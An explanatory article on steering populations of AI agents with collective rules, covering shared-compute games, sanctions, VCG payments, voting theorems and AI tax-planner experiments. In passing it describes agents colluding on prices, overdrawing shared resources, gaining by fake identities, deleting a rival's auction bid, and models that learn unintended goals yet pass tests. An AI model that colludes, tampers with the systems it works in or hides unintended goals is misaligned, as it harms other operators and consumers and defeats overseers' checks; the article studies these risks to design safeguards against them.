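# Governing populations of AI agents through taxes, votes and other collective rules

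## What does it mean to govern a population of AI agents by collective rules?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions. Nearly all the agents that researchers now study run on large language models, which also power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes the loop that turns such a model into an agent. The model plans how to make progress, the surrounding software carries out the next action (a search, a payment, a change to some code), the result goes back to the model, and the loop repeats. Reid and colleagues caution that verbs such as "plan" and "negotiate" describe an agent's outputs and don't imply human-like understanding or intent.

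An AI agent's operator is the person or organisation that runs it and answers for it. Many agents with different operators and goals form a population when they share an environment, so that what one does changes what another can do. Governing a population by collective rules means setting terms that apply to all its members, such as prices for shared resources, caps, taxes, elections, written laws and fines. A city council that wants less traffic in the centre can charge drivers to enter without knowing or changing what sort of people they are. Some researchers want to steer AI agents in the same way.

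Such populations are only beginning to form. Reid and colleagues consulted firms in mid-2026 and found that organisations ran many agents but rarely connected them on purpose. The agents mostly interacted through shared documents, calendars and code. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, expect a vast economy of trading agents to arise by accident unless somebody designs one. How far rules can reach depends on where the agents interact. A company can govern every agent inside its own systems, and a marketplace can bind the companies that join it by contract. The open internet has no central authority, and any common rules there depend on voluntary standards.

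### Five agents and one compute budget

Suppose five companies share a computing cluster, and each company's agent runs one job on it a day, either lean or heavy. If all five jobs are lean, each company gets $20 of value. A heavy job gives the agent's own company an extra $10, but it slows the cluster, and the delay costs all five companies $4 each.

| Agents running heavy | Each lean operator gets | Each heavy operator gets | Total |
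|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $20 | – | $100 |
| 1 | $16 | $26 | $90 |
| 2 | $12 | $22 | $80 |
| 3 | $8 | $18 | $70 |
| 4 | $4 | $14 | $60 |
| 5 | – | $10 | $50 |

An agent that switches from lean to heavy gains $6 for its operator ($10 of extra value minus $4 of delay), whatever the other four do. The remaining $16 of delay falls on the other companies. Five agents that work correctly and serve their operators faithfully will therefore all run heavy, and each operator ends up with $10 instead of $20. Replacing one agent with a more considerate model wouldn't help much, because its operator would lose another $6 a day while the other four kept running heavy.

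These are the payoffs of the public goods game, a standard exercise in game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each party's result depends on what the others do. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, used this game and two others to test language models. They had three models write strategies, half under instructions to serve the group and half under instructions to serve the agent's own interest. They then simulated 512 users who tended to copy whichever combination of model and instruction earned more. When the users' agents played the public goods game in groups of four, the total payoff settled 65 percent of the way from the worst possible result to the best. In groups of 64 it settled at 4 percent, and in the other two games at 23 and 15 percent, with selfish instructions dominant in all three. Real users have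 other reasons for choosing an assistant, and the strategies were fixed programs, so the figures show the direction of the incentives but don't forecast real outcomes. Something similar has already happened outside the laboratory, though. Willis and colleagues cite small code-hosting sites that went down when competing crawlers collecting training data for language models overloaded them.

Agents can produce a bad joint result without being selfish. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) gave four copies of one model the task of keeping their own electricity on. Each could draw on a shared energy reserve that refills fastest when it is half full. The prompt warned that heavy use could reduce future supply for the whole group, and the agents could not communicate. The reserve lasted as long as peak refilling covered the group's demand. In the harshest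 condition, demand exceeded peak refilling by a fifth. The agents could still have protected the reserve by switching off flexible demand, but in all three model families they overdrew it, and by rounds five to seven of 24 it had fallen, on average, below half full.

The researchers also calculated that purely self-interested users would have kept the reserve going if they had given enough weight to later rounds. The agents hurt their own future service as well as one another's, so selfishness doesn't explain the whole loss. A charge on withdrawals might prevent both harms, because it would make agents account for the later loss when they withdraw.

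*The AI risk repository* (2024) divides failures among interacting agents into miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to work together; conflict, where agents with different goals compete in harmful ways; and collusion, where agents cooperate in unwanted ways. The compute cluster is a case of conflict. More cooperation is not always the aim, because agents can collude. Reid and colleagues point out that when pricing agents settle on high prices, their operators typically profit and consumers bear the cost.

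### The vocabulary of mechanism design

If the owner of the cluster charged more than $6 for a heavy job, lean would be the better choice for all five agents. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) generalises this idea. An agent with payoff *u* receives *u* − *S* if it departs from the prescribed behaviour, where *S* is the sanction. When *S* is larger than the most that any agent could gain by departing, no agent gains by departing alone. Enforcing the sanction still requires somebody to notice the departure, judge the evidence and collect the money.

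Economists call such a set of rules a mechanism. It determines outcomes and payments based on what participants report or do. The planner is the person, program or agent that sets the rules. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that starts with a desired outcome and looks for rules that lead self-interested participants to produce it.

A planner first needs a way to compare outcomes. A social welfare function does this by combining everyone's well-being into one number, which the planner tries to raise. The simplest such function, which Willis and colleagues use, adds up the payoffs. Other functions can rank the same outcomes differently, and the economics doesn't settle which ranking is right. Suppose one company has an urgent job, for which running heavy is worth an extra $25 instead of $10. If its agent alone runs heavy, that operator gets $41 and the others get $16 each, for a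 total of $105. A planner who adds up payoffs prefers this to the $100 from five lean jobs, but a planner who looks only at the worst-off operator forbids it, because $16 is less than the $20 each operator gets when all run lean.

The planner who adds up payoffs can charge $16 for each heavy job, which equals the harm that job does to the other four companies. Before the charge, running heavy gains the operator $21 on an urgent job and $6 on an ordinary one, so only the agent with the urgent job pays the charge and the others run lean. To set the charge, the planner needs to know how much harm a heavy job does, but not which company has the urgent job.

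Other rules depend on what the agents tell the planner, which can give them a reason to lie. Suppose the planner wants to cap the daily hours of heavy computing and asks each agent for a number. The agents' favourite caps are 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 hours, and each wants the result to be as close to its favourite as possible. If the planner takes the average, honest reports give 6 hours. The agent that favours 10 can report 30 instead, which raises the average to exactly 10. Misreporting to get a better outcome is called manipulation. If the planner takes the middle report instead, this agent can't gain by misreporting, because a report of 30 leaves the middle at 6 and a low report could only move it further from 10.

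The middle-report rule is strategy-proof, meaning honest reporting is best for each participant whatever the others do. Incentive compatibility is a weaker property, which requires only that honest reporting is in each participant's interest given what the others are expected to do. For example, a planner might ask agents whether the cluster broke down overnight and pay those whose answers match their neighbours'. An agent then does best to be honest if it expects its neighbours to be honest, but if it expects them all to tell the same lie, it does best to tell that lie too. This payment rule is therefore incentive compatible as long as everyone expects honesty, but it is not strategy-proof.

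### Why institutions as well as well-behaved models

Most work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, has dealt with one model at a time. Its best-known tool is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model is trained towards the ones they prefer. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, compare this to a parent correcting a child and argue that it cannot scale to billions of agents. They call for digital equivalents of courts, markets and bureaucracies, which work through defined roles, whoever fills them. Pierucci and colleagues argue that some safeguards should sit outside the model, because a model may learn a goal its developers did not intend and still pass their tests. These proposals rest on the economic idea that institutions redirect self-interest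 rather than remove it. *Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026) gives the example of a property right, which leaves people as greedy as before but makes theft less worthwhile than trade. Such rules can be needed even when training has worked, since the five agents on the compute cluster all do what their operators want.

There is direct evidence that rules can change the result while the models stay the same. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, each instructed to maximise its own points, in four games with the same tension as the cluster. Without added rules, the models achieved on average 7 percent of the gain available from full cooperation. Letting players agree on binding contracts, with payments that depended on what each did, raised the figure to 80 percent. A mediator to whom players could hand over their decisions raised it to about 70 percent, and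 repeated play with the same partner to 59 percent. Showing new partners a record of a player's past conduct raised it to only 23 to 32 percent. In theory, all these arrangements can sustain full cooperation among rational players, though universal defection also remains a stable outcome under each. The proof did not predict which arrangement would work best with these models.

The behaviour of single models still matters. In the public goods game of Willis and colleagues, groups of Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite strategies did well even when every strategy came from a selfish instruction, while GPT-5.4 Mini groups under the same kind of instruction fell almost to the lowest possible total, so the choice of model mattered a great deal before anybody introduced a rule. But good conduct by an operator's own agents cannot protect it from other operators. Reid and colleagues argue that a company that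 configures its agents to spare a shared resource soon loses out to companies that do not, which is why they want the shared framework to enforce the limits.

Rules work only if agents respond to them. Pierucci and colleagues write that sanctions can make aligned behaviour an agent's best response "regardless of internal preferences". This claims too much, because the formula *u* − *S* assumes that the fine is measured in the same units as whatever the agent pursues. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, observe that nobody can be sure what a trained agent is optimising. Dismissal and lawsuits don't deter software whose operator can start a fresh copy. A fine works if the operator has told the agent to mind its budget, or if the operator receives the bill and then changes the agent's instructions. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) derives seven principles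 for such institutions from human ones. It accordingly bases accountability on identifiable operators.

### Three settings that are easy to confuse

Experiments with taxes, votes and laws for AI agents can look much alike on the page and still be about different things.

In some studies, the agents stand in for people. A researcher instructs a language model to act as a nurse on a certain income or as a retired voter, creates a few hundred such characters, and tries out a tax schedule or an election on them. Such an experiment can show whether a method for choosing tax rates finds good ones in the simulated economy, and it can suggest ideas to test on people. It supports a claim about real taxpayers only if separate evidence shows that the characters respond to taxes as people do. Hadfield and Koh report experiments in which language models behave like textbook economic agents or share human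 biases, but also work that disputes whether the models have stable preferences. They warn that even slight differences between people and AI agents can grow when many agents interact.

Other experiments impose rules on agents that work for an operator by writing code, buying goods or managing a power supply. Reid and colleagues list prices, quotas, rationing and automatic cut-offs as the usual instruments for managing shared resources. These experiments study the AI agents themselves, so their findings don't have to be extended from simulated characters to people. A good experiment of this kind supports the claim that a particular rule changed how particular models behaved at particular stakes. The claim may not hold for the next generation of models, or when real budgets replace play money. The experiment also doesn't establish whether the planner had any right to impose the rule.

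Agents can also make rules for themselves. In a small example from Tewolde and colleagues' study, each agent proposed a contract, the agents voted for the ones they approved of, and they then played under the winner. Results like these show what rules a group of agents will write and choose, and whether the group does better under them. They don't show self-government in a fuller sense, because the experimenters decided who could vote, how to count the votes and that the winning contract would be binding, and no operator had to consent.

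One experiment can fall into two of these settings. For example, language models may play characters with human jobs and incomes who vote on the taxes they pay. The result is fair evidence of how language models vote when told to play a nurse, but much weaker evidence of how nurses vote.

Taxes on AI companies or on the use of AI are a different subject. A token tax, for example, is a levy on the units of text a model processes. People and firms pay it, and the arguments over it concern public revenue and who should share in the gains from AI. A company ultimately pays the charge on heavy jobs too, but that charge is meant to change which jobs the agents run.

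## What do the theorems of mechanism design guarantee, and what do they rule out?

Planners such as the one who sets the charge on the shared cluster often lack the facts they need. When several agents want the same hour of computing, each knows what the hour is worth to its operator, but it may misstate that value if its answer affects the price. Mechanism design theory grew out of this problem. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), a survey for that year's Nobel prize in economics, traces the field to work that Leonid Hurwicz published in 1960. Hurwicz's definition of a mechanism covers markets, elections and tax returns.

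### The revelation principle

A planner could use sealed bids, haggling, rounds of voting or countless other mechanisms. The revelation principle narrows the search to mechanisms that ask participants for their private information and make honest answers an equilibrium, meaning that no participant gains by changing its behaviour alone. For any equilibrium of any other mechanism, one of these produces the same outcome.

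Suppose two agents bid for an hour of computing, and the higher bidder wins and pays its own bid. Each agent's value for the hour is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $10, and neither knows the other's value. In equilibrium each agent bids half its value, so an agent that values the hour at $8 bids $4. A higher bid would win more often but leave less profit from each win, and the two effects balance at half the value.

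Suppose the planner instead asks each agent for its value, halves the answer and enters the result as that agent's bid. If the agent whose value is $8 reports $6, the planner enters a bid of $3. The agent could have bid $3 in the original auction but preferred to bid $4, so it does best to report $8. The winner and the payment are then the same as in the original auction.

The construction works for any mechanism, because the planner can always ask participants for their private information, work out what each would have done with it, and do that on their behalf. A trader with a reason to lie to the planner would have had a reason "to lie to himself" in the original game (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983, *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*). The same argument holds for strategy-proof rules.

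A planner can therefore look for the best rule among those that make honest reporting an equilibrium, and if none of them achieves a goal, no other rule will. Most of the impossibility theorems rely on this second point to cover all possible rules. However, the principle does not rule out other equilibria, and participants may settle on a worse one.

### One slot of compute, three bidders

Bidding half one's value was the right strategy only because there were two bidders with that particular spread of values. With more rivals or a different spread, the best bid changes, and an agent that guesses wrong either overpays or loses a slot it should have won. Vickrey (1961), in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*, proposed removing the need to guess by letting the highest bidder win but charging the second-highest bid.

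Suppose three agents value one slot at $9, $7 and $4, and all bid honestly. The $9 agent wins, pays $7 and gains $2. It can't lower the price, because the $7 is a rival's bid. Any other bid above $7 has the same result, and any bid below $7 loses the slot and the $2 gain. The $7 agent gains nothing, but to win it would have to bid more than $9 and pay $9 for a slot it values at $7. The $4 agent would lose $5 in the same way.

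An agent can't do better than bid honestly, even if its rivals don't. Let *v* be the agent's value for the slot and *p* the highest bid among the others. If *v* is above *p*, an honest bid wins and gains *v* − *p*, and no bid gains more. If *v* is below *p*, an honest bid loses and costs nothing, while a winning bid would mean paying more than the slot is worth. The auction is therefore strategy-proof. LibreTexts' *Vickrey Auction* points out that eBay works in nearly the same way, since the going price there is the second-highest bid plus a small increment.

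### The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule

Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves extended the idea in the early 1970s from selling one object to almost any collective decision, such as which jobs to run or whether to build something. Each agent *i* reports how much every possible decision *d* is worth to it. The planner picks the decision *c* with the largest total reported value, which is the efficient decision if the reports are honest. Write *W₋ᵢ*(*d*) for the total value that everyone except *i* reports for decision *d*. In the best-known version of the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) rule, agent *i* then pays

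*pᵢ* = max *W₋ᵢ*(*d*) − *W₋ᵢ*(*c*),

where the maximum runs over all possible decisions. The agent pays the difference between what the others could have had without it and what they get with it, so the payment equals the harm that its presence does to them. In the auction, the others could have had $7 of value without the $9 agent and get nothing with it, so it pays $7. The other two agents change nothing and pay nothing. The $16 charge for a heavy job follows the same logic.

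*Groves' Scheme on Restricted Domains* (Holmström, 1979) gives a short proof that honesty is best. Agent *i* ends up with its true value for *c* minus *pᵢ*, which equals its true value for *c*, plus *W₋ᵢ*(*c*), minus a term that its own report can't affect. The first two parts add up to the value of the decision to the whole group. If the agent reports honestly, the planner chooses the decision that maximises exactly that sum, so a false report can't leave the agent better off.

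The planner may replace the maximum in the formula with any other amount that doesn't depend on *i*'s report. These payment rules form the Groves family. Holmström proved that they are the only rules that make efficient decisions strategy-proof, as long as the set of possible valuations is convex (any blend of two possible valuations is also possible) or at least smoothly connected. In these settings, any flaw common to all Groves rules therefore affects every efficient, strategy-proof rule.

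*Mechanism-Based Intelligence* (Grassi, 2026) proposes payments of this form for AI agents that each handle part of a larger task. The planner pays each agent according to how its action changes the loss, a number that measures how badly the whole system performs. The agent's net payoff is this payment minus its private costs. The only equilibrium is then the best outcome for the whole system, and no agent has to disclose its costs. The proof requires the planner to know the formula for the loss, and the formula to be smooth and convex, roughly like a bowl with a single lowest point. Tasks such as negotiating a contract rarely have such a formula. The mechanism also does not guarantee that the planner's budget balances, a limitation it inherits from the Groves family.

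### Efficient decisions and balanced budgets

Suppose an upgrade to the cluster costs $30 and is worth $15, $12 and $9 to three agents. The total is $36, so the upgrade is worth doing. In the simplest Groves rule, each agent pays the cost minus what the others say the upgrade is worth to them. The agents pay $9, $6 and $3, which leaves the planner $12 short. Other Groves rules can produce a surplus. Sharing the surplus among the agents gives them a reason to misreport, and throwing it away makes the result inefficient.

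Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved in the 1970s that if agents may hold any valuations of the options, no rule can be strategy-proof, always choose the efficient decision and always balance the payments exactly. This holds even if nobody can opt out. Walker (1980), in *On the Nonexistence of a Dominant Strategy Mechanism for Making Optimal Public Decisions*, showed that in a broad class of settings every strategy-proof rule misses the optimum "virtually everywhere".

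The budget can balance if the planner knows enough about the agents in advance. In *A Differential Approach to Dominant Strategy Mechanisms*, Laffont and Maskin (1980) studied decisions about how much of a shared good to provide. With three or more agents, the budget can balance if each agent values an amount *K* at *θK* − *K*²/2, where only the number *θ* is private. They conjectured that this was the only interesting case in which the budget could balance. They also proved that balance is impossible with two agents whenever each agent's report always affects the amount provided, setting aside one technical exception.

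Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet found payments that produce efficient outcomes and always balance, provided the planner accepts Bayesian incentive compatibility instead of strategy-proofness. But some agents, once they know their own values, expect to lose by taking part, so the planner must be able to compel them.

Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that a planner who can't compel anyone has no way out even in the simplest possible trade. They considered one seller, one buyer and one indivisible object. Each trader knows its own value for the object and treats the other's as a random draw, independent of its own, from a continuous range, and the two ranges overlap. Both traders are risk-neutral and count a dollar as a dollar. Under these conditions no rule can do all of the following:

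- move the object to the buyer exactly when the buyer values it more
- make honesty an equilibrium
- leave each trader, knowing its own value, with no expected loss from taking part
- run without an outside subsidy.

By the revelation principle, this covers every form of bargaining the two might try.

Suppose the object is an hour of computing, and each trader's value is equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $12. Trading whenever the buyer's value is higher would create an average gain of $2 per meeting. Under VCG payments, the buyer pays the seller's value and the seller receives the buyer's value, so each trader receives the whole gain and the planner must add the same amount. Myerson and Satterthwaite's formula gives $2 as the smallest sufficient subsidy, equal to the average gain from trade.

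Without a subsidy, the best voluntary rule allows the trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least $3. A simple auction achieves this: both sides name a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. In one equilibrium, a seller with a value of $6 asks for $7 and a buyer with a value of $8 offers $6.33, so they don't trade and miss a gain of $2. The rule loses 44 percent of the worthwhile trades but only 16 percent of the gains, because the lost trades are those with the smallest gains.

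| Rule for the trade | Share of possible gains | Honest reporting | Budget | Taking part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCG payments | 100% | Best whatever the other does | Planner loses $2 on average | Voluntary |
| d'Aspremont–Gérard-Varet payments | 100% | Best if the other is honest | Balances | Compulsory |
| Halfway between two named prices | 84% | Both traders shade their prices | Balances | Voluntary |
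| Fixed price of $6, take it or leave it | 75% | Best whatever the other does | Balances | Voluntary |

Efficient trade can be possible when the theorem's conditions don't hold. If the seller's value is always either $1 or $4 and the buyer's either $0 or $3, a fixed price of $2 allows every worthwhile trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite note that this solution fails if there is even a slight chance of values spread across the full range between each trader's two values. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, drop the assumption that a dollar is always worth the same to a trader. They find that efficient trade becomes possible if traders want the good more as they grow richer and their preferences don't depend too strongly on their private information.

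The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences uses the same theorem to argue that it matters who gets a slot at first, even if agents can resell it, because the agent that values the slot most may fail to buy it from the agent that holds it. Larger markets ease this problem for private goods, but larger groups make it worse for shared projects. The Academy cites a result by George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite that when a project needs everyone's consent, the chance that the group funds it falls towards zero as the group grows. This may help explain why French villages, which required unanimity to drain marshland, did so much later than English villages, which did not.

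### Voting and ranking

Many collective decisions involve no payments. Suppose seven agents choose among A, B and C by plurality. Each votes for one option, the option with the most votes wins, and ties go to A. Three agents vote for A and three for B. The last agent ranks C first, B second and A third. If it votes honestly for C, A and B tie with three votes each and A wins, which is the agent's worst outcome. If it votes for B instead, B wins by four votes to three. This manipulation depends on the tie-breaking order. If ties went to B, the last agent would gain nothing by voting dishonestly. Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?*, treat the tie-breaking order as part of the voting rule.

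Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently that the flaw isn't special to plurality. Their theorem covers any rule that takes ranked ballots, allows voters to hold any ranking, and picks a single winner without using chance. Every such rule has at least one of three defects: voters can manipulate it in some situation, it has a dictator whose favourite among the possible winners always wins, or no more than two options can ever win. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, derived this from a result about games in general, so replacing ranked ballots with some other form of message doesn't help. The theorem doesn't establish how often opportunities for manipulation arise or how large they are.

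Arrow's theorem, which is older, is about ranking options. Demuynck (2026), in *Gibbard Satterthwaite theorem*, remarks that a group often doesn't need a full ranking, because it only has to pick one option. A planner that has to allocate resources down a list of priorities does need one. Kenneth Arrow considered rules that turn any combination of individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent collective ranking. (Arrow called these rules social welfare functions, although they work with rankings and don't put a number on anyone's well-being.) Arrow proved that, with a finite number of voters, no such rule meets all three of these conditions:

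- If everybody ranks A above B, so does the group.
- How the group ranks A against B depends only on how individuals rank A against B.
- No single voter's ranking always prevails.

Majority voting on each pair of options meets all three conditions but doesn't always yield a consistent ranking. Suppose one agent ranks A over B over C, another B over C over A, and another C over A over B. Two agents then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the group has no top choice. This problem arises whether or not the agents are honest. The two theorems are still closely related, and the Academy notes that a proof of Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem converts directly into a proof of Arrow's.

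### Ways round the theorems and what they cost

The middle-report rule for capping heavy computing is strategy-proof, has no dictator and can produce many different outcomes. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not apply to it because the rule assumes that every agent wants the cap as close as possible to its favourite, which excludes many rankings. If that assumption is wrong, an agent may gain by misreporting. Suppose the agent that favours 10 hours needs all 10 for its job, and otherwise wants the cap as low as possible to save energy. If the other agents report 2, 4, 6 and 8, an honest report gives a cap of 6 hours, but a report of 2 gives a cap of 4, which this agent prefers.

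Majority voting is strategy-proof when there are only two options, but whoever picks the two options then holds much of the power. For yes-or-no decisions, it can even beat rules with payments if money that leaves the group counts as a loss. Drexl and Kleiner count it that way, unlike most of the literature on VCG. In their model, majority voting gives the highest expected welfare of any strategy-proof rule that treats voters alike, runs no deficit and leaves them willing to take part. When payments make sense, a planner can limit the sums involved by asking only a random sample of agents. Green and Laffont (1977), in *On the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods*, calculated that the best sample size grows no faster than the cube root of the population. If the sample is unrepresentative, the resulting mistake also affects everyone outside it.

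The planner can also prevent strategic voting by using chance. It can draw one ballot at random and adopt its first choice, so that no voter gains by naming anything but its favourite. In the election above, C would win one time in seven even if the other six agents all ranked it last. Or the planner can draw two options at random and hold a majority vote between them. With three options, this excludes any given option a third of the time, even one that every voter ranks first. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, proved that every strategy-proof rule that combines ranked ballots with chance is a lottery over rules in which either only one voter has any influence or only two options can win. If there are at least three options and the rule must never choose one that everyone ranks below some other, only lotteries over dictators remain. Gibbard called such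 schemes "grossly defective" as a way of making community decisions.

A planner can also settle for less than strategy-proofness and require only that each participant respond well to what the others in fact do. Laffont and Maskin (1982), in *Nash and dominant strategy implementation*, describe the results under this weaker requirement as "more encouraging". Groves and John Ledyard found rules of this kind whose equilibria are all efficient, even for shared goods. But these models assume that participants know one another's preferences, and other rules of this kind have both good and bad equilibria. The halfway-price auction has infinitely many equilibria, and the Academy reports that their gains from trade range from the maximum possible to zero. A population that starts with the wrong expectations can get stuck in a bad equilibrium.

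Computer scientists have hoped that manipulating a vote might be possible but too hard to calculate. For some voting rules, including the one that repeatedly eliminates the weakest candidate, finding a successful manipulation is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Shah points out in lecture notes that this describes the worst case. With few options on the ballot, fast methods exist for many rules, so the difficulty of the calculation is a weak defence against agents that run on computers.

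### The assumptions behind the guarantees

Even where a theorem promises honesty, it does so inside a model, and populations of AI agents can break the model in several places.

The VCG proof assumes a fixed set of participants. It compares an agent's honest report with other reports by the same agent, and doesn't consider what happens if the agent enters twice. An operator that can easily create false identities can sometimes gain by doing so.

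The theorems assume that preferences are stable. An agent can honestly report its value for the slot only if it has one, and that value must stay the same until the decision takes effect. If a language model's answer changes with the wording of the question, the model has no single true value to report. The standard VCG proof also assumes that an agent's value doesn't depend on what the others know. That assumption fails when agents bid for a dataset and each has inspected a different part of it. The Academy cites a finding by Philippe Jehiel and Benny Moldovanu that in such cases, if private information has several dimensions, generally no incentive-compatible rule always gives the object to whoever values it most.

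In this setting, agents care about payments, and a dollar counts the same whether an agent has many or few. An agent that values the slot at $9 but has a budget of $5 can't cover an honest bid. Outside this setting, the Academy writes, strategy-proof rules can't achieve much. The incentive to report honestly may also be too weak. Green and Laffont observe that in a vote on a shared project, an agent's report affects its payoff only if it tips the decision, which becomes less likely as the population grows. Honesty is still the best policy in a large group, but the benefit may be too small to justify the effort of working out one's true value.

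These guarantees assume that participants don't collude. If the $7 bidder in the auction agrees to stay out, the price falls to $4 and the winner saves $3, which the two can share. The simplest Groves rule for shared projects is far more vulnerable to collusion. If the agents that value the upgrade at $15 and $12 each claim that it is worth $50, each receives $29 from the planner instead of paying. Laffont and Maskin proved that when reports always affect the decision, no efficient rule is safe from every coalition. Their proof requires only that a single pair can collude. Pierucci and colleagues list a drift into collusion as one of their three main worries about AI agents.

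The theorems assume that the planner keeps to the rules. In a second-price auction with sealed bids of $9, $7 and $4, the winner pays $7. A seller who reads the bids could add a false one of $8.99 and collect almost $2 more. Bidders who expect this will bid less than their values and will again have to guess what others will bid. Green and Laffont require the government to commit to deciding from the agents' reports alone, even when using its prior knowledge as well would improve the decision, because otherwise agents would have a reason to adjust their reports.

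The theorems assume that agents act only within the rules. Myerson extended the revelation principle to hidden actions, such as slacking on a job, but the planner still has to know which actions are possible. In a second-price auction, an agent gains nothing by reading a rival's sealed bid, but it can gain by deleting one. If three agents bid $9, $7 and $4, the $9 bidder wins and pays $7. If it can delete the $7 bid before the auction closes, it pays $4. The proof shows only that an honest bid does at least as well as any other bid, so it doesn't cover tampering with the auction software.

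## How well can a tax schedule steer a simulated economy of agents?

The owner of the shared cluster could set a sensible charge because it knew how much harm a heavy job caused. An income tax often has the harder purpose of moving money from people who can earn a lot to people who can't. The planner sees only what people earn, not what they could earn, and people can change how much they earn. Economists have worked out the best tax for simple versions of this problem, so researchers can compare an AI planner's schedule with the theoretical best. In most of these experiments, the agents stand in for human workers.

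### Taxing income when ability is hidden

The economist James Mirrlees set out the modern form of the problem in 1971. Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *Welfare-Opaque Income*, summarise it with the equation *y* = *θℓ*, where a worker's income *y* is productivity *θ* multiplied by labour *ℓ*. The government observes *y* but not *θ* or *ℓ*. Someone who earns $40,000 a year may have worked 2,000 hours at $20 an hour or 800 hours at $50. If the government taxes everything above $40,000 heavily to help low-paid workers, the person on $50 an hour can cut back to 800 hours and have the same income as the person on $20. Because the government can't tax productivity directly, it has to tax income and allow for how people respond.

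Tax schedules usually consist of brackets, each with its own marginal tax rate, which is the share of the next dollar of income that goes in tax. If the rate is 10 percent on the first $100 and 50 percent above that, someone who earns $150 pays $35. That is less than a quarter of their income, but they keep only half of anything more they earn, so the marginal rate matters when they decide whether to work another hour.

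In 2001 Emmanuel Saez expressed the best marginal rate *T′* at a given income in terms of quantities that economists can estimate:

*T′* = (1 − *G*) / (1 − *G* + *ae*)

- *G* is the value the planner puts on a dollar held by people above that income, compared with a dollar shared out among everybody. If *G* is 0.2, a dollar in their hands counts for 20 cents.
- *a* describes how incomes are spread at the top. For the top bracket, it is the average income in the bracket divided by the average amount above the threshold. If people in the bracket earn twice the threshold on average, *a* is 2.
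- *e* is the elasticity of taxable income, the percentage by which income rises when the share that workers keep of an extra dollar rises by 1 percent.

The formula gives the rate at which a small tax rise gains as much as it loses. Suppose the top bracket starts at $100,000, people in it earn $200,000 on average, *G* is 0.2, *e* is 0.5 and the rate is 44.4 percent. If the planner raises the rate by one percentage point, the average person in the bracket pays $1,000 more on the $100,000 above the threshold. The planner values that money at only $200 in their hands, so collecting it gains $800. But they now keep 54.6 cents of an extra dollar instead of 55.6, a drop of 1.8 percent. With an elasticity of 0.5, their income falls by 0.9 percent, or $1,800, and the planner loses $800 of tax on it. The gain equals the loss, so 44.4 percent is the best rate.

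If *e* is 0.25 instead, the same rise loses only $400 of tax, and the planner should keep raising the rate until it reaches 62 percent. Two planners who agree about how much to redistribute can therefore differ by 17 points on the top rate because one thinks people respond twice as strongly as the other thinks.

The calculation leaves out any harm to workers from earning less. This is correct if they chose their hours well, because the last hour was then barely worth the effort and giving it up leaves them hardly worse off. The formula also assumes that a change in one bracket doesn't affect incomes in the others, that one worker's choices don't change another's pay, and that nobody can move income from one year to the next.

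### The AI Economist

Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020), in *The AI Economist*, dropped the formula's assumptions and let a planner learn tax rates by trial and error in a simulated economy. The agents were small neural networks, not language models. They began with no knowledge of the economy and learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and shifts towards those that bring more reward. An agent's reward rose with its money after tax and fell with the work it did. The planner was another neural network, and its reward was social welfare.

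Training the agents and the tax planner together is unstable, because the agents adapt whenever the tax rates change, and their new behaviour changes which rates are best. Very high taxes early in training can also teach agents that labour isn't worthwhile, so they stop working. In a fuller paper under the same title, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) describe addressing these problems by first training the agents without taxes and phasing in the disutility of labour. They then exposed the agents to nearly random tax rates, with a cap that started at 10 percent and rose gradually. The planner began to optimise tax rates only after the agents had learned to respond to many different ones.

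In the main experiment, four agents moved around a grid, collected wood and stone, traded them, and built houses. A house earned its builder between 10 and 30 coins, depending on the builder's skill. Each run lasted ten tax years of 100 steps. At the start of each year, the planner set the rates for seven brackets, and at the end the simulator shared the revenue equally among the agents. The agents specialised without instruction. Those with little building skill gathered materials and sold them to the most skilled agent, which built the houses.

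Zheng and colleagues compared the learned schedule with no tax, with a version of the 2018 US federal schedule, and with rates from the Saez formula. They began with a simple economy of 100 agents that met the formula's assumptions, where the planner arrived at almost the same rates as the formula. In the building economy, the planner did better than the formula on two measures of welfare. It scored 8 percent higher with four agents and 2 percent higher with ten on a sum of utilities that gave more weight to agents with low incomes. It scored 12 and 8.6 percent higher on equality multiplied by total income. The 2020 paper had reported a 16 percent gain on equality and productivity.

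The comparison was fair to the formula because it used the elasticity that gave the highest welfare. A standard regression on the agents' incomes put their elasticity at about 0.87, but the researchers also tried many other values and found that about 3 worked best. They attribute much of the remaining gap to interactions between agents. When the tax rate on incomes between 204 and 510 coins rose, the most skilled builder bought less wood and stone. Prices and sales fell, and the two least skilled agents earned less, although their incomes were well below that bracket. The formula has no term for this loss, and an inflated elasticity partly compensates by keeping rates low.

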